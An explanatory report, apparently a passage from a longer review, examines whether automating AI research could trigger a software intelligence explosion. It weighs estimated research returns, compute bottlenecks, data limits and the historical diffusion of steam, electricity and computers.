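Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run about 20 million AI researchers. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that the chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that an AI system produces in a researcher's working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. But leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even 2 million AI researchers would make the human contribution negligible.

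If the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research labour rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ reflects how much extra researchers help and β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. This growth rate rises over time if r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

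In 2023 Davidson published what Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. In the model, software, chips and spending all grow, and AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, and thought there was about a 50% chance that developers would cross that gap in under three years. Part of that speed came from companies spending more and using a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson left out both of these, assumed that AI already did all AI research, and asked whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration.

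### Estimates of r for AI software

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r by comparing growth in research effort, approximated by the number of published papers, with gains in software efficiency. Their central estimates are 1.89 for language models (90% range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). These ranges are wide, as is the range for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error (0.38 to 2.71).

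Other estimates overlap with these. Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Papers are a crude measure of effort. Language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including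 academia would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

All these estimates of r are based on the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. But the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the estimates too low.

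### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's paper-based results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take 17 months, which is the source of their figure of about a year and a half.

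The same sequence reaches a singularity after 19 months, only two months later, so its final stretch is a poor guide to the real world. The result is also sensitive to r. In the table, only r changes, while β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 (the value Chan and colleagues use) | 17 months | 370-fold |
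| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 90,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 8-billion-fold |
| 1.05 | 10 years | 10^20-fold |
| 1 | Never | – |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. If r is 1.05, software would reach even the 10^16 limit before progress became ten times as fast. If the limit is a millionfold improvement, r has to be above about 1.17 for progress to become ten times as fast. So when r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates in theory but may never become dramatically faster.

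The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress even though full automation would itself expand the research workforce from thousands to millions. Davidson and Houlden's model includes a separate initial speed-up for this reason. But the 17 months begin only when AI can do all AI research. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends to suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, which would still fall short of full automation.

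### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which requires computing power known as experimental compute. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of automated researchers have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before.

The compute bottleneck has a large effect even if researchers and compute substitute for each other fairly well. With σ at 1 and compute at two thirds of research spending, doubling only the number of researchers has a third of the effect of doubling both. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the figure for vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Compute grew along with the number of researchers over the period the estimates cover, so this adjustment does not count the bottleneck twice.

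The same adjustment changes the result of Chan and colleagues' calculation from accelerating progress to slowing progress. λ drops from 1.40 to 0.47, and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the one before. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, software doubles between two and three times in 17 months instead of nine.

The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can eventually make up for limited compute, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each software improvement to make the next one easier to find, even with fixed research effort. If that were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

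Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how much more computing power firms used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages.

One version of the analysis counts raw computing power. The other counts the number of experiments a firm could run at the size of its largest models, on the theory that tests on small models may not show what works on large ones.

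| Data used | σ if raw computing power matters | σ if frontier-sized experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but in the full data the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The versions disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the size of the largest models rose faster than the price of computing fell, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Firms spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which looks like substitution towards something cheaper in the first column and dependence on something more expensive in the second.

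Neither column is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though different definitions may explain part of the gap. In the estimates based on raw computing power, changing how computing prices are measured lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold.

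A σ just below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula for the largest possible gain from a group of tasks gives a matching figure if researchers and compute each account for half of costs. If compute accounts for two thirds, the maximum falls to about eight times. With a σ of 0.5 and equal shares, the maximum is only two times.

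One argument against a low σ is that computing power per researcher has already risen by orders of magnitude, yet a shortage of researchers has not halted progress. The argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, because frontier models have grown too.

Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli summarises, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor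 of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Only a factor of about 2.6 would have appeared at any scale.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for that result. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past progress would then understate how much progress is possible on a fixed number of chips.

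### Work that AI cannot yet do

The one-input model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives a limit on the speed-up. If AI reduces a share p of the working time to nothing and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1−p) times as fast. AI must remove 90% of the time to make research ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast.

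Critics have used this law against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The critics object that programming is only part of AI research, so even infinitely fast programmers would have to wait for experiments and for people to decide what to try next.

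The authors reply that their speed-ups already include these limits. In the scenario, a company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI. Under Amdahl's law, this would mean that programming had previously taken about three quarters of the research time. They estimate how long people would need to reach each further stage without AI's help, then divide by the speed-up. A stage that would take people four years takes one year at a fourfold speed-up, and less if AI improves along the way.

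Amdahl's law assumes that AI does a fixed share of the work, whereas *AI 2027* expects that share to keep rising until it includes research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. There is some evidence that AI is improving at this. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, choosing between options is easier than coming up with them. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

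In Tadepalli's model, too, AI keeps taking over more of the research. The one-input version implies that enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates gains in capability, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before, from gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already does.

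The Baumol effect limits the gains from efficiency alone. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers must cover more and more tasks. In the long run, whichever of the two improves more slowly limits the overall rate of progress.

Tadepalli's central estimate puts capability well above the threshold but efficiency only barely above it. The work a chip can do on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The central figure for efficiency combines four estimates, which individually give very different results.

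| Basis for the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The price of running models is the measure that most closely matches what the theory requires, but the data cover only a small set of models over about a year and a half. Efficiency progress is fast enough for an explosion in 56% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in 49%, and in another 37% slow efficiency progress is the only thing preventing one. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate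 of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model that produces the 49%. Because r is so close to 1, including compute could change the result. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and grew as fast as it did at OpenAI, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the central estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. Holding the number of chips fixed would lower r further. Another omission has the opposite effect. In the model, AI can choose research directions more cheaply than people but can't become better at it. Tadepalli notes that superhuman research taste is a prominent part of the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

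### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and show how this produces growth spurts.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. If that process becomes three times as efficient every year, training as a whole becomes 50% more efficient in the first year, 20% in the second and 7% in the third. Improving that process alone can never cut the total computing power needed by more than half. Rapid gains continue only if AI also starts to improve the other process.

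Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on chips, might already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity. If so, perfecting them would at most double AI's efficiency, whereas the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation needs more than eight doublings. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

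AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, as they are for kernels, and least with new model designs, which take large experiments to test. In July 2026 METR published a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a problem many people had already worked on, but it suggests agents can quickly use up the easy improvements and then stall.

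### Waiting for results

In the one-input model, a sudden increase in the number of researchers produces results at once, so infinitely many researchers would make software infinitely good immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even unlimited copies of the world's best AI researcher could not do that in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They cite an alternative equation by Philip Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This equation deals with the problem but is harder to fit to data.

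The calculation by Chan and colleagues assumes that every improvement in software reaches the AI researchers immediately, although training a new model can take three months or more. If companies upgraded their AI researchers only every three months and nothing else changed, progress would become ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. With an upgrade every six months, it would take about three years.

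So this kind of delay slows an explosion but doesn't prevent it, unlike a shortage of compute when σ is below 1. Developers may also shorten the delay by training models more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear by how much.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

The companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI for research, but they measure different things. Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Google reports that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, designing systems or coming up with research ideas.

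None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. Surveys cover productivity directly, but they rely on people's impressions. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more chips or people. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In past data, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has added about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling must also double research effort to keep progress at the same rate, which works out to roughly 15% more research effort per point.

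The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, the gain averages about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would now be more than nine times as productive.

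Several of these numbers could be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The 15% threshold depends on r, and at Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, 1.89, it falls to about 8%, which the 9% gain would exceed. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic improvement in their calculation, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold when all stages of development are counted. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would be about 7%.

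However, the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs and σ is 1, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point, which is below the lowest of these thresholds.

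The average also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, the gain over those points would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their estimate also predates data OpenAI published in November 2026, which show its models' errors in predicting text falling much faster than before.

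Spending data can be used to check the estimate without asking people how productive they feel. Older research suggests that raising an AI's score by one point is worth about the same as running 15–30% more copies of it. On that basis, a company would have to devote at least half of its research spending to running AI researchers to add 15% to its total research effort. No company publishes that share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could have raised AI coding's share of its research computing from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

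## Data and slow real-world feedback as limits

AI systems learn from data, such as human-written text, recordings of people at work, or the results of the systems' own attempts at a task. The growth models described so far mostly have no separate input for data. In GATE, for example, enough computing power lets AI do any task. Such a model can predict growth that is too fast if text runs short, or if nobody can quickly tell whether an AI system did a job well.

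### Data as a by-product of work

In *Data-Driven Automation*, the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia give each task its own stock of data. Doing the task adds to the stock, whether a person or a machine does it, and the data never wear out. The productivity of machines at the task is:

machine productivity = f × D^η

Here D is the amount of data, f is how useful the data are, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. Firms move a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply than people. Workers therefore produce the data that later let machines replace them, and machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

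The simulations set η to 0.2 as an illustration, not an estimate. At that value, doubling a machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data. If one task's data are half as useful as another's, machines also need 32 times as much data for the first task to reach the same productivity.

If learning does not carry over between tasks, automation can stall only when σ is above 1/η, which is 5 in this case. Machines then concentrate on the tasks with the most data, and people keep the rest. When σ is lower, tasks with little data stay in demand, so their data accumulate until machines take them over. Most estimates of σ are far below 5, so a permanent stall is unlikely in this model. A stall is impossible if data from each task help machines learn every other task, even indirectly through a chain of related tasks.

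Automation can still be very slow. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, that share halves each time t grows 16-fold. If people did 10% of tasks in year 10, they would do 5% in year 160. Their share would be shrinking by 2.5% a year in year 10 and by 0.5% a year in year 50. Under Davidson and colleagues' rule, with σ at 0.3, the human share would have to shrink by 6% every year to keep up with 10% growth in AI labour.

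Investment removes this slowdown. More machines produce more output, which generates more data, which makes the machines more productive. In the model, this loop eventually makes output infinite, which neither data nor investment could do alone. Farboodi, Koh and Xia do not estimate when this would happen. If machines already did nearly everything and never wore out, and η were 0.2, it would take about 20 years with growth starting at 30% a year, and about 200 years with growth starting at 3%. The result also requires productivity to rise without limit as data accumulate. If productivity levelled off, growth would settle at a constant rate.

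The same loop can operate inside a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that an AI company with growing revenue can buy more data long before AI visibly affects GDP.

### When public text runs short

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text suitable for training, after allowing for the benefit of reusing it. They thought it 80% likely that developers would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. If developers balance model size and data to make the best use of their computing power, the text lasts until 2028. But companies often train smaller models on more text, because small models cost less to run. If they use five times as much text relative to model size, it runs out in 2027. Chan and colleagues likewise expect internet data to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress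 after 2028.

Even a large error in the estimated stock of text would change the date it runs out only slightly. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows fourfold each year. Using four times the computing power well takes about twice as much text. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range, would therefore last less than two years longer than a stock of 300 trillion.

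In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that models could use the same text several times. Together these findings made the usable stock 10 to 25 times as large, enough for roughly three to five more years.

After running out of new text, developers could still make progress by building larger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the total gain would at most match that from about a hundredfold increase in computing power with enough data, which is a little over three years of growth in computing power at the recent rate. They expect new methods to keep progress going after that.

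### Making data go further

One such method is to learn more from the same text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. Repeating the text too often made the models worse, because they memorised it. The researchers then used a much stronger penalty against memorising and averaged several separately trained models, which matched the quality of the standard method with about a fifth of the data. In a test on mathematical text, a similar approach gave better results with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

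If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones a shortage by a little over two years. However, the main experiment used less than a millionth of the public stock of text, so the saving at full scale is an extrapolation. Achieving the saving also takes far more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and others that data will not become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. But researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as any improvement that computing power does not explain, which includes gains from better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for most of this measured progress. If so, some past progress came from selecting the best data from a limited supply.

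*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this claim with public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Most of the datasets were selections from the same archive of web pages, so there is a limit to how much better selection can help. But the test used very small models, which benefit more than large ones from careful selection. Automated researchers could also do well at choosing data, since they can train a model on each selection and compare the results.

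### Training on answers that a computer can check

AI companies can also produce new data by letting models practise. In reinforcement learning on a maths problem, a model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

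This source of data also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for steady gains on a logarithmic scale over thousands of steps, so each gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

Reinforcement learning may also have caused a one-off increase in the speed of progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that the capabilities of the best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

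Learning from text has not visibly stalled either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. But the errors were measured on OpenAI's own code, so the result is weak evidence about whether data are running short in fields such as medicine.

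### Answers that take months or years

A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds or minutes, and AI can make millions of attempts in parallel. But finding out whether a drug helps patients can take years. A company may never know whether a reorganisation worked, because sales also depend on competitors, prices and the state of the economy. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world.

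If each round of learning takes two years, a decade allows only five rounds. More AI workers could run more trials at once, but they would still have to wait for the results of one round before using them to plan the next. Noise makes the problem worse. Under a standard statistical rule, detecting an effect a tenth as large as the usual variation between cases takes roughly 3,000 cases, whereas one check can settle whether a proof is correct.

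*Data-Driven Automation* partly accounts for this, since a low f can represent tasks in which success is rare or takes many steps. But the model adds data as soon as someone does the work. Because it leaves out the wait for results, it overstates the speed of automation in medicine and management.

Existing records could still give AI a quick start in these fields. In the model, automation is steady while it relies mainly on old data, and slows once it depends on new data. Hospitals have decades of records, though these don't show how patients would have fared under a different treatment. Researchers can also use quick substitutes for slow outcomes, such as a blood test or a simulation, but the accuracy of AI trained this way is limited by how well the substitute predicts the real outcome.

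What AI learns from checkable work may also carry over to other work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that better coding seems to improve general reasoning somewhat, though he wanted much more evidence. They also model an economy with a core of tasks, such as programming, where learning from one task quickly helps AI with the others, and a periphery where learning from the core helps little. In their model, the core is automated first, and faster learning there can delay automation elsewhere by drawing machines to the core.

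However, their formula implies such a delay only if σ is above 1. If σ is 0.5, doubling machines' productivity in the core halves the productivity they need in other work before firms use them there, because the core's output becomes so plentiful that extra machines are worth more elsewhere. With a σ that low, weak transfer of learning is a more plausible cause of slow automation than competition for machines.

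### When research accelerates but the economy does not

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, feed back into research. Broad capabilities raise economic output but don't affect whether research accelerates.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them strongly enough. In the earlier example, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 1.1%, just above the 1% needed for research to accelerate. Suppose the same improvement also raises broad capabilities by 0.5% at first. If that effect stays at 0.5%, research and broad capabilities both accelerate. But if the effect shrinks by 0.3% of its current size with every 1% improvement in algorithms, broad capabilities improve more and more slowly, because subtracting 0.3 from 1.1 leaves 0.8, which is below 1. The table uses continuous growth rates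 and assumes that algorithms start by improving at 100% a year.

| Total improvement in algorithms | Growth of algorithms per year | Growth of broad capabilities per year | Level of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 10-fold | 126% | 32% | 2.3 |
| 100-fold | 158% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 200% | 13% | 4.3 |

In this example broad capabilities never exceed about 5.3 times their starting level, however good the algorithms become.

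Nobody has measured how fast the effect on broad capabilities weakens. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the effect on AI capabilities in general hardly weakens, because test scores have risen steadily with computing power over many orders of magnitude. But tests usually consist of questions with checkable answers, so they may mostly measure narrow capabilities.

Narrow and broad acceleration are also harder to separate in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, which have some economic value of their own. It could become broad if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn from very few examples or keep learning while in use.

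### The effect on forecasts

Leaving out data probably makes a model's predictions for AI research somewhat too fast. In the small-scale test of datasets and designs, efficiency rose by 57% a year when both improved, but by only 24% a year with better designs alone. If the same were true of the largest models and their data stopped improving, the returns to research (r) would fall by about half, from the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use to about 0.66. Fully automated software research would then no longer accelerate.

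That is a severe case that leaves out reinforcement learning, which suits AI research because agents can test many changes quickly and see which ones work. But reinforcement learning uses computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, using it to make up for scarce text can leave too little computing power for experiments.

The error is probably larger for economic output, because much more of the work has slow feedback. With σ at 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50% if cognitive work makes up a third of costs. If AI could learn only a quarter of that cognitive work, output would rise by 9%. If people moved into the remaining work, these gains would rise to 125% and 19%. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much work gives feedback quickly enough for AI to learn it.

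Better algorithms could shrink this error by reducing the number of examples AI needs. They would do less to shorten the wait for each result, so a forecast could still overstate the pace of progress in medicine even if data were no longer scarce.

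## How long past technologies took to raise productivity

Even when AI can do a job well and cheaply, output rises only once firms use it and reorganise their work around it. Economists call a technology's spread from first use to general use "diffusion". Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity, and critics often expect similar delays for AI. But slow adoption caused only part of those delays, because the technologies also had to improve and become cheaper.

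### Electric motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with the slow payoff from electricity. Inventors had produced the light bulb by 1879. Yet *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* recounts that at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

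Manufacturers had two good reasons to wait. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large regional power stations began to replace generators in individual plants. Many firms also owned factories built for steam or water power that still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. These firms often used an electric motor only to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines.

The larger gains came when firms built new factories and gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

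David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms a reason to use labour better. The surge was still far from explosive, with TFP across the whole private domestic economy rising by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

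### Steam engines

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to growth in output per worker. The method multiplies growth in the technology's capital per worker by that capital's share of income, then adds the savings from improvements in the technology. In Britain between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but income from steam engines was only 1.2% of national income. The extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

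| Technology and period | Contribution to growth in output per worker (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and communications in the US, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam had its largest effect on productivity 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts estimates the comparable lag for electricity at about 40 years, counted from the first commercial power stations.

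Steam was slow to raise productivity in large part because it needed better engines. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used 60% less coal per horsepower than Watt's. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Until the cost fell, water power was often cheaper, and steam did not match water as a source of power for the British economy until 1830.

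Adding steam's full 80-year lag to a model of AI would be a mistake, because such models usually project separately how good and how cheap AI becomes. The added lag should cover only the time between AI becoming the cheaper option and firms making full use of it, which for steam was much shorter than 80 years.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts's figures make this less puzzling. Between 1974 and 1990, computing and communications added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in US output per worker. That was half of the total, and more than steam ever added. Growth was slow because everything else added so little. The comparison somewhat overstates computers' lead over steam, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Without that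 adjustment, the contribution would be nearly 0.2 points lower, though still above steam's peak.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers another explanation. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to train workers, redesign jobs and develop new processes. These are investments, but national accounts mostly leave them out.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and for five years it uses 3% of its workers and machines to redesign work around a new technology. Measured output drops to 97, so measured TFP falls by 3%. In the sixth year, the workers and machines return to ordinary production, and the redesign, which cost 15 in total, starts to earn a return of 10% a year. Measured output rises to 101.5, and measured TFP jumps by 4.6%. The economy was equally efficient throughout, but measured TFP fell and then rose, and a graph of the error is shaped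 like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm at far more than the cost of its computers and other recorded assets, part of the difference may be the value of training and redesign. It could also reflect market power or optimism, so the estimates are uncertain. They find that including investment related to software and hardware puts US TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures would then have understated TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. In 2018 the effect of AI was still small but growing.

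The J-curve could mask a modest improvement from AI for years, but explosive growth only briefly. For measured growth to be 3% a year when true growth was 13%, firms starting with no unmeasured investment would have to devote 9% of all output to it in the first year, 17% in the second and 37% by the fifth.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Explosive growth refers to world output, so it also depends on when a technology reaches each country and how much people there use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

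Comin and Mestieri infer when a technology arrived in each country, and how intensively people use it, from the curve of its use over time. Use rises steeply at first and then settles into a steadier trend. If one country's curve is still bending when another's has settled, the technology arrived later in the first country. If both curves have settled but one is lower after adjusting for income, people in that country use the technology less intensively.

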